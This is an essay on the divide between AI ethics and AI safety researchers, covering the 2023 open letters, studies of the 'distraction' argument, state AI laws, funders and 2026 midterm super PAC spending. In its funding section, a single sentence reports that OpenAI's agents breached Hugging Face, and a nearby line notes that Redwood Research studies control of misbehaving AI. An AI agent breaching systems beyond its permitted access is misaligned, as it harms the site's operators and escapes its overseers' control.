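People who think AGI is hype and people who think it could end humanity can both want AI companies to disclose more and to answer for the damage they cause. Yet in 2023 the two groups often signed different letters, and sometimes attacked each other's. The tension already existed in January 2019, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article, cited by Bristow and colleagues, about bridging near-term and long-term concerns. The tension hardened around a few public documents, beginning with a research paper on the size of language models.

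### Stochastic Parrots and Gebru's departure from Google

Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) whether language models had grown too big. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Training sets had become too large to document once they were assembled, which left people harmed by a model's biases with little recourse. People also tend to trust fluent text. Israeli police, for example, arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

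The paper recommended that researchers weigh environmental and financial costs first, collect only as much data as they had the budget to document, and look for alternatives to ever larger models. It also made the skeptical claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems, because they learn from the form of language without access to its meaning. Most of the paper's complaints don't depend on that claim, since a model that understood language could still use too much electricity and repeat slurs. But the paper combined concern about present harms with doubt about what the models could do, and Bender and Gebru did the same in their 2023 writing.

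Google objected to the paper before it appeared. On December 2, 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, announced that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she returned. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) includes both accounts. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing her dismissal, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported later that month.

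This dispute was between researchers and an employer, and people worried about superintelligence had no obvious part in it. It mattered later because AI ethics researchers felt that companies favored the safety community. Bristow and colleagues record their complaint that companies punished people for raising present harms but now invest heavily in the safety community's concerns, or at least say they care about them.

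### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). OpenAI had written that independent review before training might be important at some point, and the signatories said that point had come.

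The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause included Elon Musk, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, whom the news site The Decoder described as a critic of language models. More than 30,000 people eventually joined them. The institute had hoped skeptics would sign. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered readers who still thought AGI was hype with "That's OK", then argued that increasingly powerful systems could do harm whatever anyone called them. The institute also described discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power as "deeply concerning".

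Signing the pause letter was poor evidence of what a person believed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 signatories and summarised the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk was not their main worry. They signed to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to hurry regulators along, or to get the public's attention. All of them thought companies were releasing advanced AI too fast. Thirty-seven people can't represent all 30,000 signatories, but their answers show that the letter's supporters were not a single camp.

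The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as supporting research, but the paper's listed authors objected to the letter. In a reply published on March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They called for laws requiring companies to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate.

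They refused to sign because they objected to the reasons given for the recommendations. They argued that speaking of "powerful digital minds" credits software with agency and takes the blame off the people who build it. They listed harms they thought the letter had ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also distrusted the sponsor, an institute they described as "a longtermist organization" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Another objection was to a footnote that listed eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic".

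Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also raised a more practical objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run. Mitchell also said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The letter calling for a six-month pause and the reply from Gebru and colleagues were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Both rejected leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", though the reply added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley shouldn't make them either. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls and artists whose work companies take without paying. But a six-month pause would have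 done nothing for the artists, whose work was already in the training data. People who put such harms first therefore had little reason to push for a pause.

Other opponents of the pause shared none of these worries. The essay *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* called the proposal "ill-advised" and complained that "AI doomsayers" had shaped the public story better than optimists had. Press coverage that grouped all opponents of the pause together would have put this optimist on the same side as Gebru, who wanted stricter regulation of AI companies.

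### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific measures, such as a pause or a law.

That made the statement much easier for companies to support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed at launch. Signing didn't commit executives to anything, so their signatures are weak evidence of which rules their companies would accept.

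The Decoder noted that neither Meta's leaders nor Yann LeCun, then the company's AI chief, signed. Marcus was not a signatory at launch either, although he had signed the pause letter and had just asked the Senate for more regulation. His view that humanity is too resilient to die out easily would explain the difference. He could support slowing the companies down for reasons other than extinction risk.

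*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023), published in Scientific American that August, was the critics' fullest answer. It lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. It calls these "the real threat of artificial intelligence", in contrast to an imagined power to wipe out humanity. When the statement came out, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had mentioned misinformation and malicious use, and the press release had called it crucial to address harms that people were already suffering, but the sentence that people signed included none of this.

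The executives' names also gave critics an argument they had lacked in March. Bristow and colleagues describe how talk of extinction can serve a company. It makes the product sound powerful, gives executives a leading part in writing the rules, and lets them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. Some ethics researchers would be more willing to cooperate if the safety community acknowledged that such talk can serve companies whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could acknowledge this without changing their estimates of the danger.

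### The letter to the UK summit

UK prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told him in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". They wanted the communities most exposed to harm from AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed.

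*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories that include union federations such as Britain's TUC and the American AFL-CIO, human rights groups such as Amnesty International, and technology organisations such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit "a closed door event" focused on remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that were trying to shape the rules. Their examples of harm were a worker fired by an algorithm and a loan applicant judged by postcode.

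The letter widened the dispute well beyond AI research, since its signatories included union federations representing tens of millions of workers. It also changed what the dispute was about, because a union could sign it without any opinion on AGI, whereas Gebru and Bender objected partly because they thought the feared machines were imaginary. The letter described existential risks as "remote", not impossible, and argued that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Someone who expected superintelligence within ten years would have rejected the word "remote" but could have agreed with most of the letter.

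### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the set.

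In that network, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the two labels had been assigned at random across the same network.

The 83% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Two people who write a safety paper together both get a safety score from it, so the method tends to put co-authors in the same category before anyone counts the links. Comparing the result with randomly shuffled labels doesn't correct for this. Also, 51% of authors with two or more papers matched keywords from both lists, which suggests the two groups aren't completely separate.

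Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the labels are shuffled, the share is still 86.4%. Collaboration in this network would depend on a few well-connected people however its researchers were grouped, so the concentration reveals little about the quarrel between safety and ethics.

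Co-authorship is also a poor guide to political alliances. Unions and civil liberties groups seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, and people who have never written a paper together can endorse the same bill. The study did not measure AGI skepticism either. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the division has spread to policy, citing an international report on AI safety that contains little about bias and UNESCO recommendations on AI ethics that omit long-term catastrophic risks. These documents fit their account, but governments could have divided the subject that way without being influenced by conference papers.

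### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues call the division between ethics and safety a "false binary". They name many other groups with a stake in the argument, including security professionals, open-source developers, start-up investors, regulators and people in the majority world (countries outside the rich West). People also disagree about whether open models are dangerous, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether recent progress is a real change in what machines can do. The political left and right are each split over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously.

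They worry about what political scientists call sorting, in which people come to treat a set of separate opinions as membership of a team. Anyone with mixed views then becomes harder to hear, and the stereotype starts to come true. They recommend more "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Examples would be an ethics researcher who admits that some AI advances are not snake oil and a safety researcher who criticises colleagues for dismissing algorithmic discrimination.

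The open letters of 2023 helped divide skeptics and people worried about advanced AI into rival camps. People could only sign a letter or decline, so the letters divided them more sharply than their opinions did. Mitchell wanted watermarking but could not endorse that proposal alone. Some of the people Struckman and Kupiec questioned signed a call for a pause they didn't want, and anyone reading the list of signatories would have assumed they supported one.

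The dispute is still substantive, because how likely people think uncontrollable AI is affects how much they would give up to prevent it. Bristow and colleagues' argument is strongest against the assumption that people who doubt AGI and people who fear it form two separate camps. It also allows for a real gap between the research communities, because people with overlapping opinions may attend different conferences and never meet.

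### Four ways of handling the disagreement

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four modes of engagement between the communities, and recent disputes include an example of each.

Radical confrontation aims mainly to discredit the other side. Examples include the claim that all fear of advanced AI is rooted in eugenics and the dismissal of discrimination as a "pet issue", which Bristow and colleagues record among safety advocates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful work, because it can expose whose evidence a field takes seriously. The reply to the pause letter combined an attack on the institute's ideology with recommendations to legislators about what to require.

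People disengage when they decline to discuss the substance of the dispute, for instance by treating the tension as a matter of personalities. Steven Byrnes's September 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum comes close to this, at least in its title, which calls "X distracts from Y" a "thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". Status may well be part of the fight, but a reader who stops there never has to ask whether one concern really does draw attention away from the other.

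Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a venue but talk past each other. This happens easily, even in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body with both communities in its name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as an existing effort to bridge the two. Roytburg and Miller also praise it, but observe that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like it to run joint tracks with mixed review panels, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together.

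Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which the camps work together on shared problems while stating openly where they still disagree. They find enough overlap in research on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance to make this practical. One example, from Bristow and colleagues' list of collaborations across the divide, is an open letter that asked for a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for outsiders who test companies' AI models. Researchers looking for racial bias need that protection as much as those looking for dangerous capabilities.

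Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a less demanding proposal, that the communities agree on policy measures and set aside their reasons for supporting them. The pause letter shows why the wording of such an agreement matters. Its drafters wanted watermarking, as did Gebru and her colleagues on the Stochastic Parrots paper, but the letter tied it to a story about digital minds that Gebru's group could not endorse. The Future of Life Institute has since tried broader appeals. It lists a March 2026 letter in which "a broad coalition" demands that AI serve humanity. It also lists its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is harder for skeptics to join.

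Groups that support a measure for different reasons can also fall out after it passes. They may campaign together for independent testing, then find that the budget covers tests for discrimination or tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but not both. They then have to argue about which danger is greater, a question they had agreed to set aside.

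## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The skeptics' main claim about policy is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. This distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, and whether it is true does not depend on whether the danger from superintelligence is real.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gives a strong version of it. He grants that governments could in theory handle both kinds of risk, but says "limited attention, resources, and political capital often force prioritization". The argument runs:

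1. Officials can deal with only a few AI problems at a time.
2. A danger that sounds urgent and enormous tends to go to the front of the queue.
3. So work on superintelligence displaces work on discrimination, privacy and jobs.

Talk of extinction doesn't necessarily draw attention away from present harms. Time spent on superintelligence might otherwise have gone to farm policy, or alarm about one AI danger might make officials more willing to act on the others. The effect could also differ for the public's concern, legislators' time and funders' money, so each needs its own evidence. Skeptics often make the separate claim that AI companies profit from the distraction.

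### The public's concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody could participate twice.

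Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

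Participants then rated the risks. In the February experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing them. In the May experiment, they judged how likely the risks were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and in the June experiment they judged all three. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines.

| Rating | Scale | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
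| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February), significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February), significant | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means that the effect passed the usual statistical test after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

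If the distraction argument were right, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, a fall of less than half a point in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05) and didn't recur in June. In February, contrary to the distraction argument, people who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause ordinary harms too. In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

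This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about biased software, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, while a legislature has to choose which bills get a vote. Hoes was careful in describing the result to the University of Zurich for *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful, citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", though the experiments didn't study legislators or funders.

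Later work fits the finding about the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings of extinction, they write, have not produced sustained mobilisation. If so, such warnings are unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because the first claim is about individuals and the second is about institutions.

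### Legislators' time

Laws on present harms multiplied in the American states after 2023, whereas they should have become rarer if talk of extinction were crowding other subjects out of legislatures. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, of which 67 dealt with deepfakes and two with the safety of frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

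Many deepfake laws ban a use of AI that few people defend, so a count of bills that would burden companies is a fairer test. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies. Automated or high-risk decisions accounted for 11.7% of them, employment for 9.6%, health for 8.8% and chatbots for 3.8%. Frontier models and "AI safety" together made up about 8%. Privacy accounted for only 1.7%, but that understates the interest in it, because some bills on automated decisions also include rules on personal data.

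*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and suggests that the Trump administration's efforts to override such laws may have deterred some states. But states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in those six months, up from two in all of 2025. They also passed at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Only one frontier safety bill, in Illinois, was close to becoming law.

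Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, including Colorado's, which legislators cut back heavily. This is the skeptics' best case, because discrimination is the harm they have written about most, but the explanation on record is ordinary lobbying. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market advocates attacked such laws as a threat to innovation and American competitiveness. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows that the states with frontier laws are California, New York and Illinois, so Colorado did not replace its discrimination law with a frontier law.

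Some of the same concerns survived in narrower bills. In hiring, states moved in 2026 from requiring notices to requiring audits and steps against discrimination, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*. California, New York and Illinois are also among the five states that MultiState ranks as most active on AI overall. That does not fit easily with a simple trade-off between attention to extinction and attention to present harms, although big legislatures with large staffs probably legislate more on every subject.

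A serious weakness of these counts is that they measure laws rather than legislators' time. One frontier bill can take up more of a committee's time than a dozen deepfake bills. ChatGPT also set off both the talk of extinction and the wave of ordinary AI bills, so nobody can say how many more ordinary bills there would have been without the talk of extinction. The counts make a large displacement implausible but can't rule out a small one.

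Because the European Union put most of its AI rules into one statute, the AI Act, we learn little from counting its laws. The Act covers both hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models, so any trade-off between the two would appear in its text and deadlines.

September 2026 looks like a natural test of this question, because the Sanders–Casar bill and Amodei's essay put extinction in the news. On September 10, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two chatbot laws, one of which requires independent child-safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). On September 30, he signed laws on deepfakes, watermarks, workplace surveillance and firing decisions made by AI alone (Governor of California, 2026, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*). He had vetoed an earlier version of the firing law in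 2025.

The timing makes this a weak test. California's legislature had passed the bills by mid-September, and most other states had finished for the year by July. Newsom also had another reason to sign. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), unions had told him that nine AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run, and they won seven. Any effect of September's news on what legislators draft would show up in 2027.

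### Summits and closed meetings

Skeptics can reply that surveys and state laws don't cover the places where powerful people set the agenda. O'Shaughnessy points to the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". He also argues that treating superintelligence as a security emergency moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have little access.

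The UK summit that unions and rights groups criticised in their open letter supports his view. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with severe dangers, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers answered that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That division is reasonable if those bodies do the work, and American states at least passed more laws afterwards, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who was invited.

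Some legislators accepted the distraction argument. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out.

### Do companies gain?

*AGI Hype* sets out the case that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If officials focus on AGI and it never arrives, companies sell ordinary AI under loose rules. Had officials focused on ordinary AI instead, companies would face limits on what they sell. If AGI does arrive, the consequences for the industry are unclear either way. A company that wants light regulation therefore does best by steering officials towards AGI.

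Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress fits this account. He proposed licences for future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today", and O'Shaughnessy says he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. But the reasoning assumes that rules on AGI displace rules on current products, which is disputed. The technology trade association CCIA doesn't seem to have benefited from any such displacement. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes its complaint that states are imposing too many inconsistent rules on chatbots, digital replicas and much else.

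OpenAI's conduct suggests a motive other than distraction. It opposed earlier frontier bills, then endorsed the one in Illinois as a step towards a de facto national standard, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. A large company may prefer one demanding rule to many different ones, and O'Shaughnessy warns that licensing would hurt small competitors. Companies could gain from frontier rules in these ways even if talk of extinction distracted nobody from present harms. *AGI Hype* concedes that we can't infer what executives intend from their incentives.

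### Does skepticism delay preparation for severe risks?

People worried about advanced AI make the opposite charge, that skeptics persuade officials to put off preparing for a catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* objects to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its title refers to the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So a skeptic who thinks extinction is very unlikely still needs to explain why it is unlikely enough to ignore.

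That argument is about how to reason and doesn't measure any delay. The scarcity of frontier laws is consistent with the charge, but it has other explanations. Companies lobbied against such laws. The Trump administration opposed them at state level while welcoming superintelligence, so it was dismissing the risks rather than doubting AGI. Voters also worry more about immediate harms, which gave legislators reason to start with chatbots regardless of what skeptics argued. Better evidence would be an official who dropped a measure and cited skeptical arguments as the reason.

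If attention to one danger doesn't reduce attention to another, then campaigning about biased software doesn't delay preparation for a catastrophe either. Telling officials that the catastrophe is imaginary might delay it, because that disputes the reason for preparing. Even then, the effect depends on the measure, since skeptics support some of the same safeguards. One of the laws Newsom signed on September 30 requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to verify their customers and check what they ship, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

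## Who funds each side, and does skepticism steer the money?

Research on catastrophic AI risk and work on AI's present harms mostly have different funders. Donors who made their fortunes in technology, many of them close to effective altruism, pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk. Work on present harms relies more on large foundations with broad missions, such as Ford and MacArthur. The distraction argument applies to money as well as attention, since a foundation can't spend the same dollar on superintelligence and on biased hiring software, but because the funders mostly differ, a grant to one side seldom comes out of the other side's budget.

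### Funders of AI safety

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the best-known funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants include $36 million for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Money given out of concern about future AI systems had therefore paid for expertise that OpenAI could use to investigate a breach by current ones.

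Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His forecast covers every cause, not just AI safety, and assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. Anthropic did so in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Stan points out the awkward result that independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on what those companies are worth.

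Other safety funders make smaller grants. A donor-advised fund linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $480,000 for "sociotechnical AI safety" to the MINT Lab, which studies the philosophy of AI. The lab combines technical research with other disciplines to study the risks of AI systems that act without immediate human supervision. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, is paying for opinion polls and a newsroom to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. It says defending them now costs far less than rebuilding them later. It also lists $301,600 for Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and runs its own campaigns, including the 2023 pause letter.

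Some of the money paid for staff in Washington. Under its earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge in policy and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. An office that can't afford a specialist gets one free, and that person may brief a legislator or comment on a bill. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Brendan Bordelon, Politico, 2023) describes the arrangement and critics' fears that the network was steering Congress towards speculative dangers and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda.

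The fellowships are good evidence that safety funders gained access to officials, but showing influence would require finding a decision that changed because of a fellow's advice. A foundation worried about discrimination could buy access the same way, so the method does not favour one view of AGI over another.

### Funders of work on present harms

On October 14, 2025, ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and Omidyar Network among the members. Several of them had joined an earlier pledge announced with then-Vice President Kamala Harris.

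The $500 million combines grants that each foundation makes through its own programmes with contributions to a shared pool, so the total may include grants members would have made anyway. The pool's first round came to just over $18 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

The foundations explain their grants as a matter of who gets to decide about AI. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) promises "people and communities beyond Silicon Valley" a stake in AI's future. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation wants "fundamental rights" built into technology. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, says communities need "a seat at the table". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that received $500,000, published his remarks. *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence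 with $500 million*, an Associated Press story on MarketBeat, describes the coalition as a response to the disproportionate influence of wealthy AI developers.

None of these statements mentions AGI or describes AI as hype, and Palfrey speaks of "the promise of AI". Their reasons would apply whether AGI arrived next year or never, because people could want a say over AI in either case.

Some of the money nevertheless goes to prominent AGI skeptics. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* lists twelve grantees, including the AI Now Institute and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google and where Alex Hanna works. Granted AI also reports that MacArthur separately gave $2 million each to AI Now and to an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a mainstream think tank. The coalition also funds the Council on Foreign Relations, and one of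 its five subjects is security, including civilian AI with military or criminal uses. A funder that mainly wanted to spread doubt about AGI would probably have chosen a narrower list. It seems more likely that the foundations chose DAIR and AI Now for their work on accountability, and that their skepticism about AGI was incidental.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

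Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million. It also lists Joe Lonsdale, the investor who prefers lawsuits to a regulator, as a backer.

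The network's full budget is hard to establish. Its super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million by late in the campaign, according to Molly White's site Citation Needed. But Leading the Future had already announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, which may explain some of the difference. The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

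Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the parent organisation from spending the company's money on elections. That condition has limited effect, because using Anthropic's money for other expenses leaves more of the group's other funds for elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists another $30 million from undisclosed donors. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its own business.

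Citation Needed puts Public First's election spending at $23.3 million and Leading the Future's at $37.6 million. Those counts fall short of the $79 million total, so the final gap may differ.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's law on frontier models, which the industry disliked. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

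After New York the industry became cautious. A week before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

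The largest late spending was $4.8 million from super PACs linked to Leading the Future in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future's network or Public First's lost.

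Win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office says 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Public First's candidates had won everywhere except in Bores's race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that a group can produce such a record by mostly backing favourites. It reports that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which their candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

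Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured AI. It did not report how many of the Republicans who survived had similar records, so the figure alone can't show whether those records contributed to the defeats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats also won control of Congress in the same elections. Some of the defeated Republicans would have lost whatever they thought about AI. Newsweek's scale runs from "AI Booster" to "AI Skeptic", but it measures policy positions, so a member of Congress could get the lowest score for wanting strict rules on a technology they expected to surpass human intelligence.

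### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, blames fear of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. When warnings about extinction spread online in September 2026, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and competition from open-source AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes the charge as part of a view, common among Trump's Silicon Valley allies, that the panic is manufactured.

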